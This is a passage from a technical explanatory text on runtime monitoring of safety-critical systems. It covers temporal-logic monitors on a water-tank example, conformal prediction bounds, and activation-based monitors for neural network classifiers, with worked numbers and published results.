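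Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse the usual solution, a three-valued version of linear temporal logic proposed by Bauer and others. The verdict depends on all the ways in which the trace could continue:

```
satisfied:   every infinite continuation meets the specification
violated:    no infinite continuation meets it
undecided:   some continuations meet it and others do not
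```

The verdict on the rule "always below 100" can only change from undecided to violated. The verdict on "the tank will some day be half full" can only change from undecided to satisfied. For "the valve stays closed until the level drops below 20", the verdict can change to either violated or satisfied. If the valve opens at 30 litres, the trace violates the rule, and if the level reaches 19 with the valve still closed, the trace satisfies it.

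A final verdict never changes as the trace grows, because every continuation of the longer trace also continues the shorter one. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls the corresponding monitor states trap states, which the monitor can enter but not leave.

Other versions of temporal logic treat the end of the trace as the end of the run and need only two verdicts. They suit a system that has stopped: if workers scrap the tank before it is ever half full, the claim that it would some day be half full is false. While the tank is in use, the observation has ended but the run has not, so Amjad and colleagues prefer to keep reasoning about infinite runs.

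### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor has to judge a formula as a whole, because the verdicts on its parts do not always determine the verdict on the whole. For example, a claim might say that the valve will eventually be open or will eventually be closed. Before the first observation, both halves are undecided, but the whole claim is already satisfied because the valve is always either open or closed. If the second half instead says that the tank will eventually be half full, both halves are still undecided, and so is the whole claim.

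Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, sets out a construction that gets such cases right. It uses Büchi automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it can pass through certain states infinitely often while reading it. The construction has five steps:

1. Build one Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that meet the formula, and another that accepts exactly the traces that violate it.
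2. Mark every state from which the automaton could still accept some continuation.
3. Convert each automaton into a deterministic machine that keeps track of all the states the automaton could be in after a finite trace.
4. Run the two machines side by side. If no marked state remains in the machine for the formula, report "violated". If none remains in the machine for its negation, report "satisfied". Otherwise report "undecided".
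5. Merge states that behave identically, which gives the smallest possible monitor.

For the rule "always below 100", the automaton for the formula has one state and stays in it while the level is below 100. The automaton for the negation accepts any trace in which the level reaches 100 or more. At 98 litres, both automata can still accept some continuation, so the verdict is "undecided". At 100 litres, the automaton for the formula has no transition it can take, so the verdict is "violated". The finished monitor has two states, one for each of these verdicts.

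In the worst case, the monitor's number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Engineers build the monitor once, before the system runs, and it then only has to look up one transition for each observation.

Another technique, formula progression, avoids building the automaton. After each observation, the monitor rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For example, when the valve goes from open to closed, the valve rule becomes "closed for the next two steps, and the valve rule from now on". Amjad and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that this yields the same verdicts as the definition, provided the monitor detects when the remaining formula is certain to hold or certain to fail. That check can take a lot of computation. A faster one may miss some cases and leave the verdict undecided for longer than necessary.

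### Properties that no finite trace can settle

For some requirements, a monitor of this kind can never reach a verdict. Amjad and colleagues give the example "every request is eventually acknowledged". In the tank, a similar rule would be that whenever the level falls below 20 litres, it later rises above 80. No finite trace can settle whether the tank meets this rule, because the level could still rise above 80 and stay there, which meets the rule, or fall below 20 and stay there, which violates it. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

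A property is monitorable if a monitor can detect that a trace satisfies or violates it, but researchers define this differently. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart require that a final verdict remain possible after every finite trace. A weaker definition requires only that at least one finite trace lead to a final verdict. The rule "either the valve is open at the second step, or the level passes 80 litres infinitely often" meets only the weaker definition. If the second observation shows an open valve, the trace satisfies the rule. If it shows a closed valve, no finite number of later observations can determine whether the trace satisfies the rule.

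Safety properties are monitorable even in the strong sense. If some continuation of a trace violates the property, the violation shows up after finitely many steps, so a monitor can still reach a final verdict. If no continuation violates it, the trace already satisfies it.

Engineers can often make a liveness property monitorable by adding a deadline, which turns it into a safety property. Expressing a real-time deadline requires a timed logic, and according to *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), research into which timed-logic properties are monitorable began only in 2025.

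A monitorable property may still never get a final verdict. As long as the tank works properly, the rule "always below 100" stays undecided, perhaps for decades. For a safety property, "undecided" is the best verdict a monitor can return unless a violation has become impossible.

### During the run or afterwards

An online monitor processes each observation as the system runs, while an offline monitor reads a recorded trace later. Although they serve different purposes, both can use the same automaton and reach the same verdict on the same trace.

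Engineers use online monitoring when someone or something can still respond, for instance by sounding an alarm or switching to a fallback controller. The monitor has to keep up with the system, and collecting observations can slow the system down. Offline monitoring cannot influence the run, but it can take as long as necessary. It suits debugging, evaluating tests and investigating accidents. Engineers can also use it to check old logs against a new rule, or to count how many episodes of a training run broke a rule.

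A log can make the order of events look more important than it was. If two independent valves close almost simultaneously, the log lists one before the other, although the opposite order was just as possible. For such systems, Leucker proposes specifications in a logic that does not distinguish between orders of independent events, so the monitor gives the same verdict whichever order the log records. However, the monitor can be enormously larger, because its size can grow faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

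### The tank's trace

Suppose there is no shield, and the agent opens the valve at 94 litres. The valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the level rises to 96, 98 and then 100. The third column shows the verdicts of a monitor given only the specification. The last column shows what a monitor could add if it were also given the tank's dynamics.

| Time | Level | Verdict from the trace | Possible levels when the valve may next close |
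|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 94 | undecided | 94 to 100 |
| 1 s | 96 | undecided | 96 to 100 |
| 2 s | 98 | undecided | 98 to 100 |
| 3 s | 100 | violated | |

The monitor without a model reports the violation when the tank is already full, while the monitor with a model can warn three seconds earlier, at 94 litres, because the level could then reach 100 before the valve can close. But it can only warn that a violation is possible. If people draw water as fast as it flows in, the level will stay at 94. Even at 98 litres, one second before the tank could be full, the level may still not reach 100.

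For some systems, a model of the dynamics lets a monitor report a violation before it happens. In the reachability example, a car that is 24 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second will hit it two seconds later, even with full braking. A monitor without a model would still report "undecided" at this point. A monitor with a model considers only continuations the car can physically follow, and since none of them avoids the wall, it could report a violation at once.

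A monitor that gives worst-case warnings, like the shield from the safety game, depends on an accurate model and ignores probabilities, so it may warn often. Its warnings are also of limited use once the valve has opened, because the valve rule forbids closing the valve early.

### A margin instead of a verdict

The verdict "undecided" is the same at 50 litres as at 98. Signal temporal logic makes the difference visible. Its basic statements compare measured quantities with limits, and its temporal operators carry time intervals, so that G[0,3] means "at every moment in the next three seconds". Besides a yes or no, each formula has a margin, the robustness measure that some researchers use as a reward. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, list the rules for calculating it, which include:

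```
margin of "level < 100"   =  100 − level
margin of "not φ"         =  −(margin of φ)
margin of "φ and ψ"       =  the smaller of the two margins
margin of "always φ"      =  the smallest margin of φ in the interval
margin of "eventually φ"  =  the largest margin of φ in the interval
```

On the tank's trace, the margins of "level < 100" at the four moments are 6, 4, 2 and 0 litres. The margin of "always below 100 during these three seconds" is the smallest of them:

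```
min(100 − 94, 100 − 96, 100 − 98, 100 − 100)  =  min(6, 4, 2, 0)  =  0
```

A trace satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. If the margin is zero, the result depends on whether the rule allows the limit itself. This rule does not allow it, so the trace violates the rule. If the tank also had to hold more than 97 litres at some point in the same three seconds, the margin of that requirement would be max(−3, −1, 1, 3), or 3 litres. The margin of both requirements together would still be zero.

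While the tank fills, the monitor can report the margin shrinking from 6 to 4 to 2, so an operator can see the trend. The margin can be misleading when a formula combines different quantities, such as litres and degrees. The smaller number may not belong to the more serious problem, so engineers have to choose sensible scales.

A margin calculated from past observations, like the three-valued verdict, does not indicate what the system will do next, so a monitor has to predict its behavior to warn of likely violations.

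### When the monitor cannot see the true state

*Science of Safe AI* names the lack of ground truth during operation as a limit of runtime monitoring. For example, the specification may concern the real water level while the monitor receives only noisy gauge readings. A hidden Markov model represents this situation as a system that moves between hidden states with certain probabilities, where each state produces observations with certain probabilities.

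Suppose the valve has to stay open for another second, and the monitor estimates that the tank holds 96 litres with probability 0.8 and 98 litres with probability 0.2. The gauge then shows "high", which it does with probability 0.1 at 96 litres and 0.9 at 98. The monitor multiplies each level's probability by the probability of a "high" reading at that level, then rescales the two results to add to 1.

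| True level | Before the reading | Chance of "high" | Product | After the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 litres | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 98 litres | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The tank cannot fill up within a second from 96 litres. If it has a 0.5 probability of doing so from 98 litres, the risk is 0.69 · 0.5, or about 0.35. The monitor repeats this calculation after every reading and raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold.

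In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn the probabilities the monitor needs from simulated runs in which the true states are known. As in robust shielding, they use intervals instead of single estimates, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any probabilities within the intervals allow. If the chance of filling up from 98 litres is only known to lie between 0.4 and 0.7, the monitor reports a risk of 0.69 · 0.7, or about 0.48.

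Skurka and colleagues compare their monitors with an ideal one, which uses the true probabilities to make the best possible estimate of the risk from the same observations. A monitor is cautious if its estimate is never lower than the ideal monitor's. They prove that an interval monitor is cautious whenever the true probabilities lie within its intervals, and show how to calculate the risk in polynomial time.

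The method starts with intervals from almost 0 to almost 1 and narrows them as it simulates more runs. If new data contradict an interval, it gives the earlier estimate less weight, so the interval adjusts faster. It then tests the monitor on sample traces by calculating the lowest and highest risk for each. If the average gap between the two is too large, it simulates more runs in the parts of the model that cause the gap. The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of runs goes to infinity, but this result gives no confidence level for a finite number of runs, unlike the intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for robust shields.

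The test cases included an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, a robot trying to avoid another robot, and the board game Snakes and Ladders. The models had between 101 and 21,520 states. Skurka and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and usually tested the monitors on 500 traces. They compared the interval monitors with ordinary hidden Markov models and with two methods that learn to predict risk directly from observations.

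The interval monitors missed fewer dangerous situations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, without raising many more false alarms. The exceptions were the largest test cases and a version of Snakes and Ladders in which some of the variables were hidden from the learner. In one of the robot tasks, the ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, though usually only slightly, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference was greatest in a model built to contain dangerous regions that simulated runs rarely reach. There the ordinary hidden Markov model sometimes gave a low risk estimate for highly dangerous traces, because it was learned from too few examples and could not represent the resulting uncertainty.

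The targeted simulation helped in some tasks and made little difference in others. In the best case, the learner explored only about two thirds as many states to get an equally good monitor. For a robot task with 2,161 states, learning took about 110 seconds. Each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, which is slower than the ordinary model's 1.8 milliseconds but fast enough for many robots.

For the two largest airport models, the method did not work well. One did not finish within 12 hours, and in the tests that did finish, every method produced estimates far from the ideal monitor's. The comparison with the direct methods is also limited, because one of them was designed for systems without random dynamics. The results support using intervals rather than single estimates in models of up to a few thousand states, provided a simulator reveals the true state and the engineers know which variables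 matter.

### Turning past errors into a bound

Many systems have no usable Markov model, but a neural network may still predict their next few seconds reasonably well. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to such forecasts without assuming anything about how the network works. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use it to predict the margin by which a system will satisfy or violate a formula in signal temporal logic.

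The engineers first set aside a number of recorded runs that played no part in training the network. For each of these k calibration runs, they calculate how much too optimistic the forecast was:

```
error  =  predicted margin − actual margin
```

They then sort the errors and choose a bound C:

```
C  =  the p-th smallest error,  where p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up
```

Here δ is the permitted probability that the error of the next forecast exceeds C. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, p is 95. If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it lands in one of the first 95 places, called the coverage, is therefore at least 0.95.

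Suppose C is 3 litres for the tank. When the valve opens at 94, the network predicts that the level will rise by the usual half a litre a second, to 95.5. The predicted margin is 4.5 litres, which is more than 3, so the monitor gives the all-clear. In the run where the level climbs to 100, the actual margin is zero, so the error is 4.5 litres and the all-clear is wrong. The guarantee allows an error larger than C in up to 5 per cent of runs. The worst-case monitor would have warned in this run, but also in the many runs where the level rose only slightly.

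The guarantee holds even when the network is poor, but the network's large errors make C large, so the monitor seldom gives the all-clear. The method needs at least 19 calibration runs for δ = 0.05 and at least 999 for δ = 0.001. With fewer, p is larger than k and there is no finite bound.

The 95 per cent is an average over all runs and all possible sets of calibration runs, so it is not guaranteed for each situation separately. If one run in 20 takes place during a sudden change in water pressure, the forecasts could fail in all of those runs and the coverage would still be 95 per cent. It also does not mean that 95 per cent of the all-clears are right. If the monitor gives the all-clear in only one run out of ten, half of its all-clears could be wrong, because that would still be 5 per cent of all runs.

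Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ = 0.05. The error stayed within the bound in 96 of the test runs, and no all-clear was wrong. In a driving simulator, they monitored two controllers that steered a car through a long left turn, with only 200 calibration runs each. The error stayed within the bound in 95 of 100 runs for each controller, and one all-clear was wrong. These figures closely match the theory, as expected when the test and calibration runs come from the same simulator.

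Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect version that bounds the error of the predicted state at each future step and calculates the worst margin within those bounds. It shows which part of the specification is at risk of being violated, but it is more conservative and needs more data. For the F-16, they divided δ among 200 time steps, which left 0.00025 for each and required at least 3,999 calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues later avoided this division by scaling the errors and using only the largest one in each run. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a proof of concept for a monitor that uses conformal prediction to warn test pilots in advance.

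### When the distribution shifts

The ranking argument requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every order of the runs is equally probable. A change in weather, traffic or water consumption can break this condition. Each policy update can also break it in a system that is still learning, because the updated policy produces different runs. *When Environments Shift* (2026) says that the guarantees "collapse" once the distribution shifts.

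Zhao and colleagues choose a larger bound from the start. They assume engineers know a limit ε on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. They then require coverage of 1 − δ + ε on the old data. With 99 calibration runs, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, C becomes the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th.

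They tested this on a recorded F-16 flight with added random noise, which had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. The target coverage was 80 per cent. In 50 repetitions, the direct method reached the target only with the enlarged bound, while the more cautious indirect method reached it even without enlarging the bound.

If ε is at least as large as δ, no finite bound exists, because all the additional runs could be of a kind that never occurred before. Even a small change in conditions can reach this limit. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to move a box past a human inspector, and Zhao and colleagues shifted the range of starting positions by one centimetre in each direction. They estimated the shift in the errors at 0.051 for the direct method. That was acceptable with their δ of 0.2, but with the common choice of 0.05 there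 would have been no finite bound. They estimated ε from runs under the new conditions, which engineers may not have before deployment. They suggest that in practice engineers can treat ε as a tuning parameter, but then the guarantee holds only if the chosen value is at least as large as the actual shift.

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on the shift. It adjusts the bound after each forecast, once the true outcome is known. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) gives the rule:

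```
αₜ₊₁  =  αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)
```

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate the monitor currently uses to choose C, and errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.018, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each hit raises αₜ by 0.002. The two effects balance when there are nine hits for every miss.

Adding up the rule over T forecasts gives the average miss rate:

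```
average miss rate  =  α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (λT),  with t = T
```

Since αₜ stays roughly between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks as T grows. After 1,000 forecasts the average can still be off by nearly 5 percentage points, and after 10,000 by less than half a point. This holds however the environment changes, but only for the long-run average. Just after a sudden shift, when errors may matter most, the monitor may miss several times in a row before it adjusts. The method also needs a stream of outcomes to learn from, which is easy to get when forecasting the water level one second ahead but harder for rare events.

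A shift can also make a monitor too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a system that predicts the costs of AI agents. Its developers calibrated the predictions on short conversations and applied them to long ones. With a fixed bound, coverage rose to 98.8 per cent, above the 90 per cent target, so the system needlessly rejected work. The adaptive rule brought coverage back to 90.0 per cent.

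Counting every miss equally is questionable when some are far more harmful than others. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) therefore makes the adjustment depend partly on how harmful a violation is, to limit both the severity and the frequency of violations.

*When Environments Shift* describes a method that lets a system adjust to a shift in its surroundings before it makes any mistakes. The method assumes that the shift depends on a quantity the system can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how the behaviour of the surroundings varies with this quantity. During operation, the system measures the current density, generates matching calibration data and calculates a new bound from them. It remained safe in simulations under several kinds of shift. But the bound depends on the accuracy of the generated data,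 and the system would miss a change that does not show up in the measured quantity, such as drivers becoming more aggressive at the same density.

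## How can a monitor check a neural network whose task has no written specification?

The water tank's monitor compared measured levels with limits in a formula. Nobody can write such a formula for "this image shows a stop sign", and Seshia and colleagues saw no practical way to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of 136 works, that the right answers are also often unavailable during operation, so engineers track changes in the data as a stand-in for the network's accuracy.

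Some monitors check single inputs by comparing the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on the training images. They warn if the two differ too much.

### Recording which neurons fire

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, and each neuron computes a number from the outputs of the previous layer. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero if that number is negative. The neuron is off when this happens and on otherwise. When the input is an image, neurons in the layers close to the output tend to respond to high-level features, so the pattern of which ones are on roughly describes the features present.

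Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build a monitor from these patterns once training is over:

1. Run the network on all the training images again and note the on-off pattern in one layer near the output.
2. For each class, such as "stop sign", store the patterns of the images that the network classified correctly.
3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons.
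4. In operation, take the class that the network outputs for a new image and look up the image's pattern in the set for that class. If the set does not contain it, warn.

Suppose the layer has four neurons and the stop signs in the training data produced the patterns 1101 and 1100. A new image produces the pattern 1001, and the network classifies it as a stop sign. The monitor warns if γ is 0 but accepts the image if γ is 1, because 1001 differs from 1101 in only one place. The pattern 0011 differs from both stored patterns in at least three places, so the monitor would warn even with γ = 2.

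These sets grow quickly. In a layer of 40 neurons, each stored pattern adds 40 others at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2. Cheng and colleagues store the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure in which a lookup takes time at most proportional to the number of neurons. The diagrams become impractical at around 200 neurons. For larger layers, the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the output.

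Cheng and colleagues point out that staying within the stored set can count as a safety property. The monitor checks this property exactly, but it comes from the training data, not from a definition of a stop sign. A warning therefore proves only that no correctly classified training image of that class produced a similar pattern, and the network's answer may still be right.

### False alarms and missed errors

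The first results showed that a network often classifies an image correctly even when its activation pattern is new. Cheng and colleagues tested a network that classifies German traffic signs, and monitored 21 neurons for the stop sign. The network misclassified about 3.27 per cent of the validation images, but the monitor with γ = 0 flagged 32.92 per cent, and about nine in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Twenty-one neurons can form about two million patterns, far more than there are training images, so even an ordinary stop sign often produces a new one.

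With γ = 3, the monitor flagged only 4.58 per cent of the images, and just over half of those were errors. The published percentages fit a set of 240 images, in which false alarms fell from 71 to 5 and detected errors from 8 to 6. Because the test was so small, the apparent gain is uncertain.

A second test, on handwritten digits, shows the drawback more clearly. The network misclassified 119 of 10,000 images. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Cheng and colleagues report.

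| Permitted distance γ | Images flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

A larger distance makes each warning more credible, because a pattern must be more unusual to trigger one, but it also makes the monitor miss more of the network's errors. With γ = 2, nearly a third of the warnings are right, but the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing the monitor on labelled validation images and increasing γ until a warning is likely to mean an error. That rule doesn't account for the missed errors, which matter most if the monitor is used for safety.

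### Boxes around the neuron values

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records the range of values that each neuron takes on the correctly classified training images of a class. Unlike an on-off pattern, these ranges reflect how strongly each neuron fires. The ranges form a rectangle for two neurons and a higher-dimensional box for more.

In their example, five training inputs of one class give the following values for the two neurons:

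```
(0.02, 0.33)   (0.04, 0.30)   (0, 0.27)   (0, 0.30)   (0, 0.39)
```

The box therefore runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. Suppose the network assigns two new inputs to this class. The first produces (0.03, 0.35), which lies inside the box, so the monitor accepts it. The second produces (0.10, 0.35), and the monitor rejects it because 0.10 is above 0.04. An on-off monitor would accept both new inputs because they turn both neurons on, as the first two training inputs did.

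A box can also include combinations of values that never occurred in training. The point (0.04, 0.39) lies inside this box, although its two values came from different training inputs. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide the training inputs of each class into clusters with similar values and draw a separate box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an input if its values lie in any box for the predicted class.

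Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron. On the handwritten digits, the box monitor checked 10,000 images in about 2 seconds for four layers. The on-off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer, and it ran out of memory on the 84-neuron layer of the traffic-sign network.

Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but the monitor may then accept more inputs that it should reject. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged them by 10 per cent for the traffic signs, because with fewer than 1,000 training images per class the boxes were too tight. They also show that if no further input of a known class could enlarge the boxes, every rejected input lies outside the predicted class. Engineers cannot confirm that this condition holds, and even when it does, an accepted input may still belong to a different class.

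Henzinger and colleagues designed the method for kinds of input the network has never seen. For example, a network trained on three kinds of clothing has to assign a picture of a fourth kind to one of the three. The network's confidence doesn't reliably show that the picture is of a new kind, because in their test it often assigned such pictures to a known class with a probability close to 1.

A newer version replaces the yes-or-no decision with a score. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) count how many limits an input breaks for the box it fits best. The point (0.10, 0.35) breaks one limit, and (0.10, 0.45) breaks two. They tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A random image from a very different collection, such as handwritten digits, scored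 higher than a random familiar image about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For images from more similar collections, the figure was 91 per cent. With 100 classes, these figures fell to 88 and 77 per cent.

### What a "provably robust" monitor proves

On a laboratory race track, a monitor of this kind gave too many false alarms because of details such as slight changes in the light. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, therefore allowed for small changes when building the monitor. For each training image, a verification algorithm calculates lower and upper limits on the value of every monitored neuron across all images that differ from it by at most Δ in each pixel. The box must contain these whole ranges, not only the values that the training images produced. For example, if such a change could raise a neuron's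 value from 0.04 to 0.08, the box must extend to at least 0.08.

The monitor is therefore guaranteed never to warn about an image within Δ of a training image. Engineers can also apply Δ to the values in an intermediate layer, which gives the same guarantee for images whose values in that layer are within Δ of a training image's.

The proof covers when the monitor will not warn, not whether the network's answers are correct. If a change smaller than Δ makes the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, the monitor is guaranteed not to warn. The proof also does not show that the monitor will warn about any unusual input, since a monitor that never warned would meet the same guarantee. Cheng found that some monitors without false alarms gave very few warnings.

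The best standard monitor on the race track raised false alarms for 0.62 per cent of the images, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125 per cent. At ten images a second, false alarms fell from one every 16 seconds on average to one every 80. The monitor still detected darkness, construction sites and ice on the track about as often as before. This experiment is better evidence of the monitor's usefulness than the proof is, but it was a preliminary test with a few staged hazards.

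### Is an unfamiliar input a wrong answer?

All these monitors assume that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on others. This assumption conflates whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data with whether the network handles it correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) separate the two questions in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*.

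A network can handle unfamiliar inputs well. Guérin and colleagues examined one that classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 80.4 per cent after they doubled the images' brightness. If a monitor treated all the brightened images as unfamiliar, about four out of five of its warnings would be false alarms. When the brightness was quadrupled, accuracy fell to 37.9 per cent, but nothing in the images determines how much brightening makes an image unfamiliar.

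A network can also make errors on familiar inputs. To measure how many errors a novelty detector would miss, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one, using their knowledge of which images came from which collection. In one set of tests, they added images of unknown classes to the familiar ones, so every answer the network gave on an added image was an error. In at least half of these tests, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, and every error it missed was on a familiar image. It missed a larger share in tests with altered images and in tests with deliberate attacks on the network.

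The 7 per cent depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. A network with 93.7 per cent accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 images of unknown classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94 per cent. If it adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14 per cent. Even a perfect detector would therefore miss most errors in a system that seldom receives unfamiliar inputs.

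A simple box monitor caught 75 per cent of the errors on average across 54 tests, and 68 per cent of its warnings were right. Building the boxes without misclassified training images, as Henzinger and colleagues had done, raised the share of errors caught to 77 per cent. Monitors can rank differently when judged by the errors they catch than when judged by the novelty they detect, and Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge them by the errors they catch.

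Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a network's internal values are not even a reliable sign of novelty. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task did not require the network to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs produced much the same internal values as the cats. A common detector, which scores novelty by distance from the training values, scored a dog higher than a familiar image only 53.7 per cent of the time. They found that larger networks and more data do not remove the problem.

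Such detectors can be useful despite this argument, as the scores above 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 show. But success with one kind of novelty is little evidence of success with another, because an engineer cannot know in advance whether the network has learned the features that would set an unknown object apart.

Engineers can also train a monitor directly on the network's errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one that predicts when an object detector has missed a person. Such a monitor doesn't need to use novelty as a stand-in for error, but the engineers must first collect labelled examples of the failures they want to catch.

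### Finding a runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network learned from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

The first monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check the operating conditions. It rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles away or banks by more than 10 degrees. The second monitor compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with their usual ranges in the training data. The third is a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output.

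The study uses three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. The residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. The availability cost is the share that the network gets right but the monitor rejects.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
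| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The network was wrong on about a fifth of the images, partly because the study set a strict standard for locating the runway. Together, the monitors caught almost half of these errors but also needlessly rejected 31.1 per cent of all images.

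The benefit looks smaller when compared with random rejection. The three monitors together rejected 40.8 per cent of the images, giving a safety gain of 9.7 per cent. Rejecting the same share at random would have given about 8.2 per cent. The network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent of all images without any monitor.

The network was wrong on 38 per cent of the images the box monitor rejected, but on only about 22 per cent of those each of the other two monitors rejected, which is barely above the network's overall error rate. The low figure matters less for the first monitor, which is meant to keep the network within its intended conditions whether or not it would have made an error.

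The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of them. The monitor for image properties rejected every image and so caught every error, while the box monitor caught about 6 per cent of the errors. In medium fog, the network was right on 74 per cent of the images, but the monitor for image properties rejected about four fifths of those. With medium frosted blur, both monitors missed more than 80 per cent of the errors.

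These results support combining monitors, because the box monitor misses most errors on damaged images and the image-property monitor is unreliable on ordinary ones. However, Dario and colleagues consider the combination's availability too low for safety-critical systems. They deliberately kept the image-property monitor simple, so a better one might reject fewer images needlessly.

### Checking answers against each other

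A monitor can do without both a definition of a stop sign and a record of the network's internal activity if it checks a different property. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, require similar inputs to receive similar outputs. For a run with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on and outputs z₁, z₂ and so on, the specification is:

```
for all i and j:   if distance(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε,  then distance(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ δ
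```

A robust image classifier should give two almost identical pictures the same label. For a system that decides on loans, the same requirement expresses individual fairness, because two applicants with nearly the same features should get the same decision. If the system approves one of them and refuses the other, the monitor raises an alarm at the second decision and shows the earlier, conflicting cases to a human expert. The requirement is a safety property because no later decision can undo a violation.

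The monitor cannot identify which of the two decisions is wrong. It also raises no alarm if the system treats both applicants equally badly, or if a network classifies every stop sign as a speed limit sign.

A violation during a run proves that the system is not robust for all possible inputs, but a run without violations does not prove that it is. Gupta and colleagues consider it more practical to require robustness only for the inputs that occur during the run. Any classifier must change its answer somewhere, and two very similar inputs on either side of that boundary violate robustness for all possible inputs. They violate the weaker requirement only if both occur during the run.

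Unlike the automata that monitor temporal logic, this monitor needs a memory that grows with the run, because each new input may conflict with any earlier one. Gupta and colleagues therefore use search methods that find every earlier input within distance ε of the new one. Their monitors took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision for networks with more than 350 million parameters. They report that methods for proving robustness in advance usually fail above about 1,000 neurons. The monitor avoids this limit because it doesn't analyse the network, but its search slows as inputs accumulate or contain more features.

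In the image tests, networks trained for robustness had fewer violations than ordinary ones, but still a considerable number. Some of the test images were deliberately distorted, so these results do not show how often violations would occur in normal use.

Engineers also have to choose the distances, which affect the verdict. Two photographs of the same stop sign from different angles can differ in almost every pixel. Gupta and colleagues compare what images show by using a second neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then measuring the distance between the lists. If the lists don't reflect how similar two images are, the monitor may miss a violation or report a false one.

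## What can be done once a monitor sees danger?

The monitors described so far only issue warnings. A person or another system has to respond, and a late response cannot undo the damage. Runtime enforcement lets the monitor block or replace an action before it takes effect. How well this works depends on which events the monitor can influence and how early it acts.

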